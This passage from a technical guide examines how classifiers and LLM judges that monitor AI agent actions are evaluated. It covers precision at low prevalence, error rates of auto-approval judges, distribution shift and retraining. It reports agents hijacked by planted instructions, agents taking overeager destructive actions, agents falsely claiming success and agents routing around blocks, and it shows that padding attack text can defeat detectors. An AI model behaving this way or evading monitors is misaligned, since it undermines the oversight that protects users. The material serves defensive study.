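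The team trained several detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions to measure the effect of prevalence. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, including 225 hard negatives that resemble attacks. Each detector scored a session after it had finished, so recall here is the share of hijackings found afterwards, not the share of harmful actions prevented. For the trained detectors, the threshold was the score that 80% of the attacked training sessions reached, and the team didn't adjust it on the test data. They then used the precision formula to estimate precision if 1% to 10% of sessions contained a successful attack.

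They also tested AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge that Meta released. It checks whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set, and flags a session if it flags any step. The table gives the results at a prevalence of 2%.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (tools and behaviour) | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 203 | 0.076 |
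| GRU (sequence of calls) | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 58 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 233 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 324 | 0.054 |

The logistic regression raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, one alert in 250 would be correct. The GRU's AUROC was 0.057 higher, but its precision was three times as high because its threshold produced far fewer false alerts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many cases to be usable.

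A reported precision is also hard to interpret without knowing which harmless sessions the test contained. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting average precision at a stated prevalence alongside AUROC. This measure takes the precision at each threshold and weights it by the recall gained there:

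average precision = sum over thresholds of (increase in recall) × (precision).

In the invented log, flagging group A gives a recall of 0.6 at a precision of 0.30. Adding group B raises recall to 0.8 and lowers precision to 0.08, and adding group C raises recall to 1.0 and lowers precision to 0.01. Average precision multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step and adds the results, which gives (0.6 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.08) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.198, compared with 0.01 for random flags. For the logistic regression on AgentDrift, average precision fell from 0.523 at a prevalence of 10% to 0.156 at 1%.

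Some test sets contain so many failures that even a poor detector would have high precision. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs were failures, and precision was 0.97 to 0.99. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. If only 1% of runs were failures, the paper's false-positive rate of 10% would limit precision to about 9%, even if the detector caught every failure. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

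### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an LLM judge replaces the user's approval. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons about each action the filter flagged. Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

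| | False positives, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to nine of 52 cases, so it is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent cases, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

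where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For nine of 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks it runs from 4.4% to 7.3%, so the gap between the two miss rates is unlikely to be chance. The synthetic leaks were probably easier to recognise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had noticed the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

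The prevalence of overeager actions in Claude Code's traffic is unknown, but the formula can show what precision would be at an assumed value.

| Assumed prevalence | Precision, fast filter alone | Precision, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The second stage greatly improves precision but misses more overeager actions. With only 52 overeager cases in the test, the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This uncertainty hardly affects precision, which stays between 15% and 19% at a prevalence of 0.1%. But the amount of harm that gets through depends directly on the miss rate, so it is uncertain by a factor of about three.

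Newer figures cover misses but not false alarms. In May 2026, Anthropic still put the share of overeager actions caught at about 83%. In the tester study published in August, the judge caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also reported that after it gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the judge's miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Such changes could also affect the false-positive rate, so the 0.4% from March may be out of date.

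The August announcement also includes a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge helps, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when permission checks were switched off. The test also used only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repetitions of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the evidence is closer to zero successes in 72, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 5%.

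Performance also depends on the kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of both kinds of error on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which it describes as a different workload from Anthropic's.

OpenAI has a similar judge for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge's recall on synthetic cases because the company's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The judge denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be correct denials, since users sometimes approve dangerous actions.

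### A test protocol

An operator can avoid most of these problems by deciding before the test which actions to include and which figures to report. The classifier and its threshold should be final by then, and the test actions should come from later sessions, as described earlier for data splits.

The harmless test actions should include a random sample of ordinary traffic and a separate set of hard negatives, such as genuine bills with new bank details. The operator should report a false-positive rate for each set, then average the two rates, weighting each by its set's share of real traffic. If 5% of the harmless sessions in Abbasi and colleagues' test had been hard negatives instead of 27%, the logistic regression's false-positive rate would have been 13.1%, and its precision at 2% prevalence would have been 10.7%.

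The test set can have a larger share of harmful actions than real traffic does, because the formula corrects precision for the difference. Discarding harmful cases to imitate a low prevalence wastes data. When Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, the interval for average precision at 2% prevalence was about two and a half times as wide.

The operator rarely knows the true prevalence, so they should calculate precision for several possible values. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use that suggests how low these values should go. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran without review in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. The judge reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. If it caught 90% of harmful actions in real traffic and every denial was correct, about eight of the reviewed actions were harmful, or 0.08%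 of all 10,000. Fewer of the reviewed actions would be harmful if some denials were false alarms. More serious events are rarer. SecurityBrief reports that another OpenAI monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. Prevalence values from 0.01% to 2% would cover most of these possibilities.

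The operator should choose the threshold without using the test set, because trying several thresholds on it and reporting the best result overestimates performance. A threshold set on training scores may also perform worse on new data. Abbasi and colleagues aimed for 80% recall this way, but the GRU reached only 68% on new sessions, perhaps because it fitted its training examples too closely. A separate validation set gives a more realistic threshold. If harmful examples are scarce, the operator can set the threshold using only harmless validation actions, so that it flags a tolerable share of them.

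Reviewers need to know how many alerts to expect. The number per 1,000 actions is

1,000 × (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The table applies this to the two ways of flagging the invented log, assuming that recall and the false-positive rate don't change with prevalence.

| Prevalence in the invented log | Alerts per 1,000, A only | Precision, A only | Alerts per 1,000, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
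| 2% | 26 | 46% | 107 | 15% |
| 1% | 20 | 30% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 15 | 4% | 94 | 0.9% |

When harm becomes 20 times rarer, the number of alerts falls by less than half for group A alone and by only an eighth for both groups together, so a steady number of alerts is not evidence that precision has stayed the same.

If an alert stops the whole session, the operator should also measure errors per session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent, but they usually aren't. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe for calls that leak information, reports that flags cluster in particular sessions. With the threshold set so that the probe halted at most one in 20 sessions where the agent refused to leak, it caught only 10 of 38 leaking sessions by their first leak.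 Agents can recover from a block without involving the user. Cursor, a coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions its classifier checks but interrupts users at least once in only about 7% of chats.

An operator should report a confidence interval with every rate, including a rate of zero. Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision could be as low as 15%. To estimate a recall of 83% to within five percentage points, an operator needs about 220 harmful examples. The Wilson formula for these intervals assumes independent cases, so if the test contains many related actions, the operator should use a bootstrap instead. This means repeatedly drawing whole sessions or tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. The middle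 95% of the results form the interval.

Comparing the classifier with a simple baseline shows whether it is worth the extra work. In the invented log, a rule that flags every irreversible action would raise 200 alerts per 1,000 actions and catch 640 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier catches 800 with half as many alerts by flagging groups A and B. On staged attacks, the operator should also test a word-count classifier to check whether wording alone gives the attacks away, and run the agent without any protection to measure how many attacks succeed.

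The last step before the classifier controls anything is a trial on live traffic, in which the system records scores but doesn't act on them. Existing safeguards, such as permission prompts, stay in place. The trial directly measures the number of alerts, and people can estimate precision by labelling a sample of the flagged actions.

Recall is harder to estimate because someone also has to look for harm among the actions the classifier didn't flag. Suppose reviewers of the invented log correctly label all 10,000 flagged actions and a random 1,000 of the 90,000 others, and find two harmful ones in that sample. The 95% interval for the number of missed harmful actions runs from about 50 to 650, so recall could be between 55% and 94%. Reviewers can narrow this range by labelling more of the unflagged actions with the highest scores, provided they weight the results to account for how often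 they sampled each score range.

A silent trial also can't show how the agent would react to a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. An agent might also try to get the same result in a way the classifier doesn't recognise. The operator can find out how the agent reacts by turning on blocking for a small share of sessions and checking what it does after each denial.

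## When current actions differ from the log

A classifier's test results apply to new actions only if they resemble the actions in the log. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and it develops quickly because agents keep getting new models, tools and tasks. A shift can make risk scores too high or too low while riskier actions still score above safer ones. It can also make safer actions score above riskier ones, which is worse because changing the threshold can't correct it.

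### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for an action's features and *y* for its label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The probability of a given combination of features and label is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*).

The classifier estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the rate of harm among actions with the same features. The kinds of shift differ in which part of the equation changes:

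- Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(*x*) changes, but P(*y* | *x*) stays the same.
- Changed prevalence (label shift): P(*y*) changes, but P(*x* | *y*) stays the same.
- Changed relation between input and harm (concept drift): P(*y* | *x*) changes.

In the invented log, the inputs would change if people asked the agent to make more of its usual payments. Suppose group A grows from 2,000 to 12,000 actions and 30% of them still do harm. The tree's scores remain correct, but the reviewers' queue of groups A and B doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 actions.

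Prevalence would change if nine in ten harmful actions disappeared from every group and the harmless ones stayed. Group A would then contain 60 harmful actions among 1,460, or 4.1%, but its score would still be 0.30. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC would stay the same, because the odds of harm fall by the same factor in every group. An operator who knows the new prevalence, π′, can correct the scores:

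new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Without the correction, the operator would keep reviewing group B, where a review costs 5 and now prevents an expected loss of only 1.3.

The relation between input and harm would change if a company introduced a workflow in which the agent takes payees from suppliers' invoices. Suppose this adds 10,000 harmless payments to group A, which had 2,000 actions, 600 of them harmful. The group now has 12,000 actions, and its true rate of harm falls from 30% to 5%. The tree still gives each action a score of 0.30, so it predicts 3,600 harmful actions instead of 600.

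| Change to the invented log | True rate, A | True rate, B | True rate, C | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.5% | 0.22% | 0.88 |
| More payments of the same kind | 30% | 2.5% | 0.22% | 0.93 |
| Nine in ten harmful actions disappear | 4.1% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.88 |
| New workflow with harmless payments | 5% | 2.5% | 0.22% | 0.82 |

The tree's scores are 0.30, 0.025 and 0.0022 in every row. AUROC changes in two of the rows because the mix of actions changes. Neither a changed nor an unchanged AUROC on new data proves whether the scores are still right.

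With the costs used earlier, the error in the last row doesn't change any decision when reviewers are available, because 5% and 30% both fall in the review range. Without reviewers, the operator should block actions with a risk above 9.1%. Based on the tree's score, the operator would block group A, which would cost 11,400 × 50 = 570,000, while allowing it would cost 600 × 500 = 300,000.

The kind of shift also depends on the features. If the tree had a feature that identified the new workflow, the old payments would still have a 30% rate of harm and the new ones a rate of zero, so only the mix of inputs would have changed. The tree would still need labelled examples of the workflow to learn that it is safe.

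### New policies, new tasks and attackers who adapt

A new policy can change the labels even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose the operator of the invented log forbids the agent to delete files in shared folders, and group C contains 900 such deletions that annotators labelled harmless. The group now has 1,100 harmful actions instead of 200, so its rate of harm rises from 0.22% to 1.2%. This is above the 1% at which review becomes worthwhile, but the classifier still gives the group a score of 0.0022. Policy changes are easier to handle than most shifts, because the operator knows when they happen and can relabel the old log. A classifier retrained with a feature for shared folders would then send those deletions to review without the rest of group C.

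New tasks may matter little if the agent uses familiar tools for them. This held for the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested on the synthetic benchmark AgentDrift, but not for Zavrak's metadata classifier on RAS-Eval.

Attackers change their methods deliberately, and they write part of the classifier's input. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to have shorter tool outputs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked test session, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the logistic regression that used tools and behaviour, and from 68% to zero for the GRU, a recurrent network. They measured only the effect on scores, so it is unclear whether agents would still obey the longer text. But the test shows how little an attacker might have to change to evade a classifier that relies on a feature like output length.

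### A new model behind the agent

GPT-4 led a language model capability index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and models held it for a median of about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports.

Operators usually switch models less often, since they have to test each new model and may prefer to stay with one company. But going by Epoch AI's release dates, an operator who always used Anthropic's newest Opus model would have switched three times between November 2025 and May 2026. If this operator waited two months for harm to appear before labelling actions, the newest labelled actions would often come from a model the agent no longer used.

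Changing the agent's model affects classifiers much more in some studies than in others. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, used 1,198 runs by agents based on six models. Half of the runs contained a simulated backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when the agent meets a trigger, such as the word "confidential" in a request. Sanna trained each classifier on one model's runs. Average accuracy was 92.7% on new runs by the same model but 49.2% on runs by the other models, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

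Timing features, such as the delay between steps, varied most between models, while patterns in the order of calls were fairly stable. A faster model changes every timing feature without making any action more dangerous. This could push all scores to the same side of the threshold, which would give 50% accuracy on this balanced test even if the classifier still ranked the actions perfectly by risk. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifiers had lost all useful information.

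When Sanna trained on all six models and added the model's identity as a feature, accuracy was 90.6%. This approach does not help when a new model is first used, because the log contains none of its runs. The same-model results may also be too favourable, because Sanna checked that every backdoored run differed clearly from the benign average in at least two features.

Advani found a smaller effect with detectors of false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. The AppWorld detector applied boosted trees to the sequence of app calls. Advani trained it on three of four agent models and tested it on the fourth, holding out each model in turn. Mean AUROC was 0.856 (range 0.826 to 0.898), compared with 0.972 for a random split and 0.953 for a split by task.

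On tau2-bench, the detector used the agent's closing message and averaged 0.913 across eight left-out models, compared with 0.940 on a random split. It scored lowest, 0.847, on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success. In both benchmarks, the training data also covered the left-out model's tasks, so these tests changed little except the model.

Larger changes reduced AUROC more. When Advani trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, mean AUROC was 0.67 for boosted trees and 0.70 for logistic regression. Training on agents from 2024 and testing on those in the newer benchmark gave AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.73.

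*OpenClawBench* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned detector, which looks for anomalies in how agents carry out tasks, performed almost as well on runs from a model left out of its training data. Trained without any runs by gpt-oss-20B, the detector reached an F1 of 0.767 on 455 of them, compared with 0.793 for the version trained on all six models. It flagged 16.0% of the runs, the same share that were labelled anomalous. These figures are consistent with 56 correct flags, 17 false alarms and 17 missed anomalies, so the shares match only because the two kinds of error were equally common. The result comes from a single training run on controlled tool-use tasks, and 73 anomalies are too few to reliably measure a difference of 0.026 in F1.

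Part of the disagreement may come from the training data. Sanna trained each classifier on runs from one model, while the detectors in the other two studies were trained on runs from three to seven. Advani's detectors also used no timing features. An operator who expects to change models should therefore collect runs from several models if possible and be wary of features that depend on speed.

### New tools

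Tool coverage measures how familiar an agent's current tools are:

tool coverage = current calls to tools that occur in the training log / all current calls.

Suppose the agent in the invented log gets a new tool, `schedule_transfer`, which accounts for 15,000 of its next 100,000 calls. Tool coverage is then 85%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the risk is unfamiliar, because most future harm could come from the new tool. It also doesn't reflect changes within a known tool, such as when a payment tool begins to accept foreign accounts.

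Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names from detectors trained on all of them. They kept the sessions and thresholds the same.

| Detector | AUROC, full coverage | AUROC, zero coverage | False-positive rate, full coverage | False-positive rate, zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
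| Logistic regression, tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| GRU with dropout on tool names | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |

The GRU went from the best of the three ordinary detectors at full coverage to the worst at zero coverage. The order began to reverse between 78% and 48% coverage, so a detector could lose its advantage when only about half of the calls go to new tools. Coverage did not affect the logistic regression without tool names, but that model raised too many false alarms to be useful when attacks are rare.

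The GRU failed because of an input it had never trained on. It represents each tool by 32 numbers learned during training, and uses one further set of numbers for any unknown tool. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the GRU never learned useful values for this set. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, shrank these numbers until they were far smaller than those of real tools.

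When the team left a whole domain, such as banking or email, and all its tools out of training, the GRU's tool inputs raised the risk scores of harmless sessions by an average of 6.5 in log-odds, compared with harmless sessions in training. With familiar tools, the difference was 0.5. An increase of 6.5 would turn a score of 0.01 into 0.87.

The logistic regression that used both tools and behaviour had a similar fault. Its inputs include how often the agent called each known tool, and these counts are all zero for a session with only new tools. Few training sessions were like this. The zeros added the same amount to the log-odds of every session in a new domain, between 1.7 and 1.9 depending on the domain, which multiplied the odds of an attack by five to seven. This didn't change the order of sessions within a domain. The ranking got worse because the model had learned its behaviour weights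 in combination with tool counts, which no longer helped to tell sessions apart.

Dropout on tool names prepares the network for unknown tools by replacing each tool name with the "unknown" symbol 20% of the time during training. The network learns how to interpret the symbol and to use other evidence when a name is missing. Dropout didn't worsen performance on familiar tools, and it kept the false-positive rate almost constant across all levels of coverage. It doesn't provide information about what a new tool does, though. In all five left-out domains, the GRU with dropout still ranked sessions slightly worse than the logistic regression that used only behaviour.

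Leaving out a domain is an extreme test because AgentDrift's domains share no tools. On recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a similar test didn't consistently reverse the ranking of the two logistic regressions. An operator who adds one or two tools a month would probably have milder problems, but dropout takes so little compute that it's worth using anyway.

### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on new AgentDojo tasks. The table gives AUROCs on AgentDojo.

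| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression, tools and behaviour | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| GRU | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embeddings of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift were about as good as guessing on AgentDojo. The last column shows that this isn't simply because hijacked sessions in AgentDojo are hard to recognise. Word counts did best on each benchmark separately because each has its own telltale wording, which is useless on the other. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful attack, so the test can't show which difference lowered performance the most.

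AlignmentCheck, Meta's LLM judge, was not trained on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. It judges whether each action serves the user's request, a question that stays the same when the tools change. It also benefits from descriptive tool names, because a language model can guess what `schedule_transfer` does but not what `fn_17` does. Hiding all tool names on AgentDrift lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. The AgentDojo result may be somewhat too high, because Meta had evaluated the judge's prompt on that benchmark.

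Despite its good ranking, the judge would raise too many alerts. It flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of the benign ones. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the judge flagged only 3.8% of benign sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift. An operator can't assume that the alert rate on one set of tasks will apply to another, even for a judge that needed no training.

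### Agent-Sentry on unfamiliar tasks

A shift can also be severe when all the tools are familiar. Sequeira and colleagues trained Agent-Sentry on the tasks they had generated and tested it on the original, hand-written tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Both sets used the same seven agents with the same tools.

| First stage of Agent-Sentry | Benign runs allowed, generated tasks | Benign runs allowed, original tasks | Attacks blocked, generated tasks | Attacks blocked, original tasks |
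|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 96.4% | 64.4% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| Rules | 89.3% | 79.1% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

With boosted trees, the share of benign runs that the system wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 35.6%. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this to the original tasks containing new sequences of tools and new patterns in where arguments came from, and to those tasks leaving more decisions to the agent. In a typical original request, the agent has to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number and amount both come from untrusted text. In most of the generated requests, the user supplied at least one of the sensitive values.

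This resembles the invented workflow that takes payees from invoices. A payment whose details all came from untrusted text was usually an attack in the training data, but it was often what the user wanted in the original tasks, so the same features indicated much less risk there.

The rules may have coped better because they allow any action that matches none of them. The trees have no such default, because every action ends up in some leaf of each tree. Sequeira and colleagues expect the system to treat unfamiliar actions as ambiguous and send them to its LLM judge. But the system does this only for actions that score between 0.33 and 0.66, and training boosted trees doesn't ensure that unfamiliar actions will score in that range.

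The size of the drop is uncertain. The original tasks supplied only 126 benign runs, and the 64.4% figure is an average over seven agents, one of which had 11 benign runs. Some of these runs may also be hard to classify regardless of the training data. When the trees were trained on runs of the original tasks combined with a tenth of the generated runs, the system still allowed only 69.1% of benign runs. However, that may be because the original tasks supplied too few examples to learn from.

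### How trees and networks fail on unfamiliar inputs

A tree scores an unfamiliar action like the training actions that passed and failed the same tests. Suppose the agent in the invented log gets a tool called `pay_by_card`. No feature represents this tool, so all five tool-identity features are zero. A tree that tests whether the call uses `send_payment` would put the card payment in the same branch as searches and emails, and its score could be very low. Features such as reversibility and the origin of arguments would still work, provided someone records that a card payment is hard to reverse.

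Networks tend to make more extreme errors than trees when a number is outside the range of the training data. Suppose the largest payment in the invented log was 500 and a logistic regression had learned the formula *z* = −5 + 0.006 × amount. A payment of 500 then gets a score of 0.12, and a payment of 5,000 gets almost exactly 1. Networks with hidden units of the kind described earlier also continue in a straight line far from their training data, so they may give every large payment a score near 1, and even the harmless ones would be blocked. A tree can't extrapolate, so it would give both payments the same score and may miss a real danger.

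Networks that use text have an advantage with new tools because similar names and descriptions get similar embeddings. On AgentDrift, the detector based on embeddings had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959 when Abbasi and colleagues left a domain out of training. However, it did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, so it may have recognised wording that AgentDrift uses in every domain.

The choice between trees and networks may matter less than the features. In Advani's airline and retail tests, boosted trees had almost the same AUROC (0.67) as DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model (0.66). The trees and logistic regression differed mainly once the training data included 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. The AUROC of logistic regression then rose to 0.83, while that of the trees fell to 0.54.

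### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

If a shift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every action, their order stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. The embedding detector came close to this in the left-out domains. In three of them, the log-odds of harmless sessions were 5 to 7 higher than in training, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, the threshold was too high, and recall fell to 35% and 62%. The ranking stayed good in all five, so a new threshold for each domain would have corrected much of the error.

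If only the prevalence changes, the ranking also stays the same. Here the actions keep their old scores while their true risks change, but the remedy is again to adjust the scores or the thresholds.

When the relation between input and harm changes, the ranking of groups by risk may or may not stay the same. In the invented log, group A remains the riskiest group when its rate of harm falls from 30% to 5%. If the new workflow grew until group A contained more than 24,000 actions, with the same 600 harmful ones, its rate would fall below group B's 2.5%. Reviewers who started with the highest scores would then check group A first, even though group B was riskier.

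When the tools were new, the GRU no longer ranked attacks reliably above harmless actions, and its threshold no longer fit. A different threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing many more attacks. An operator can't tell from the scores alone which of these problems they have. A sudden rise in high scores could mean that the threshold no longer fits or that attacks have become more common, and the operator would need to label some of the new actions to find out which.

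## Monitoring and retraining in use

Once a classifier decides which live actions run, its operator has to notice when it no longer predicts their risk well and repair it without making things worse. The main difficulty is getting labels, because they take time and reviewers' work, and blocking an action prevents anyone from finding out what it would have done.

### Checks that need no labels

An operator can track tool coverage, the distribution of each feature, the distribution of risk scores and the alert rate every day without labelling any actions. But each of these measures can look normal while the classifier is failing.

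Tool coverage falls as soon as an agent starts calling a new tool, often before the tool has caused any harm. But it stays at 100% if the agent uses a familiar tool for a new purpose, such as paying accounts named in suppliers' invoices.

Feature distributions can reveal this kind of change. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of training actions in each category, *pᵢ*, with the current share, *qᵢ*:

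index = sum over categories of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

The index is 0 if no group's share has changed. In credit scoring, a rule of thumb is that values above 0.1 are worth investigating and values above 0.25 indicate a major change. In the invented log, the workflow that takes payees from invoices raises group A's share of actions from 2% to 10.9%, which gives an index of 0.16. The ban on deleting files in shared folders gives an index of 0 because the agent behaves as before, even though group C now has more than five times as many harmful actions.

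Checking many features also causes false alarms. If 16 features varied independently and each had a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, about 15% of days would have at least one.

Monitoring the score distribution produces fewer irrelevant warnings because the scores mostly reflect the features that influence the classifier, but it can't reveal a danger that the classifier scores as low. For example, if a decision tree gives payments by the new tool `pay_by_card` the same low scores as searches, the distribution moves towards the safe end.

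The alert rate is the easiest figure to track, but it hardly changes when harm becomes rarer.

The monitors in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, are fitted to an agent's healthy runs and raise an alarm when a new run departs from that pattern. Dubey fitted a monitor to an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Tool coverage would have missed this problem because the tools were the same, but the alert rate would have revealed it immediately. After Dubey refitted the monitor on the second agent's healthy runs, AUROC was 0.885.

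### Small labelled samples

Even a small number of labels can show that a group's rate of harm has changed. Suppose reviewers label 20 random actions from group A. If its rate of harm were still 30%, the chance of finding at most one harmful action would be

0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ = 0.0008 + 0.0068 ≈ 0.8%.

Such a result is therefore strong evidence that the rate has fallen. If the invoice workflow has lowered the true rate to 5%, the result has a 74% chance, so the test usually detects the change. The test is much less sensitive to smaller changes, and if the rate fell to 15%, the chance would be only 18%.

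Groups where harmful actions are rare need larger samples. In group C, where 0.22% of actions are harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two harmful actions on average. The chance of finding seven or more would be about 0.8% at the old rate and 96% at the 1.2% rate that follows the ban on deletions.

Repeated tests produce false alarms too. If the operator repeats the group A test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the weekly results instead of judging each separately. With six harmful actions expected in each sample of 20, the update could be

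new sum = max(0, old sum + 6 − harmful actions found − 1).

If the rate of harm stays at 30%, the sum keeps returning to zero. If the rate falls to 20%, reviewers find four harmful actions a week on average, so the sum rises by about one a week. The operator raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit chosen in advance. A similar sum, with the signs reversed, detects increases in the rate. Dubey uses the same method within single runs to detect problems that develop slowly.

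These tests work only if reviewers can recognise the harm by the time they label the actions, since some of it appears late.

### The missing outcomes of blocked actions

Suppose the operator of the invented log has no reviewers and blocks group A because its risk is above 9.1%. None of the group's actions run in the next period, so the new log contains no harm from them. If the operator retrains the tree on this log alone, there are three simple ways to treat the blocked actions, and all of them go wrong:

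- If the operator counts them as harmless, group A has 2,000 harmless actions and a score of 0. The tree learns that the most dangerous group is the safest.
- If the operator leaves them out, the only remaining actions with untrusted arguments are those in group B. The tree has no reason to ask about reversibility, so it gives group A the same score as group B, 0.025.
- If the operator counts them as harmful, group A gets a score of 1. The system keeps blocking the group even if a new workflow makes most of its actions harmless.

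Under either of the first two choices, the next version allows group A, and 600 harmful actions run at a cost of 300,000. Their outcomes then appear in the log, and the version after that blocks the group again.

A similar error can occur when people review actions. If a reviewer stops a fraudulent payment, no fraud takes place, so a correct flag would look like a false alarm in a log that records only outcomes. The operator should therefore store the reviewer's judgement separately from the outcome.

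The payment company Stripe had this problem with its fraud classifier. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat reports that a model retrained after a year of blocking suspected fraud performed much worse than its predecessor, both in validation and in use. The team had kept the same features, algorithm and amount of data. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributes the decline mainly to the training data, from which the earlier model had removed most of the obvious fraud.

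Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where if a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. The problem is a special case of sample selection bias, which researchers had studied earlier.

A method called contraction uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two reviewers of agent actions each receive 1,000 comparable cases at random, and the lenient one approves 900 while the strict one approves 700. The operator takes the 900 approved actions, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 that the classifier scores as riskiest. If the remaining 700 caused less harm than the strict reviewer's 700, the classifier is better at choosing which additional actions to stop. The operator can't use this method to assess a classifier that would allow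 more actions than the lenient reviewer did.

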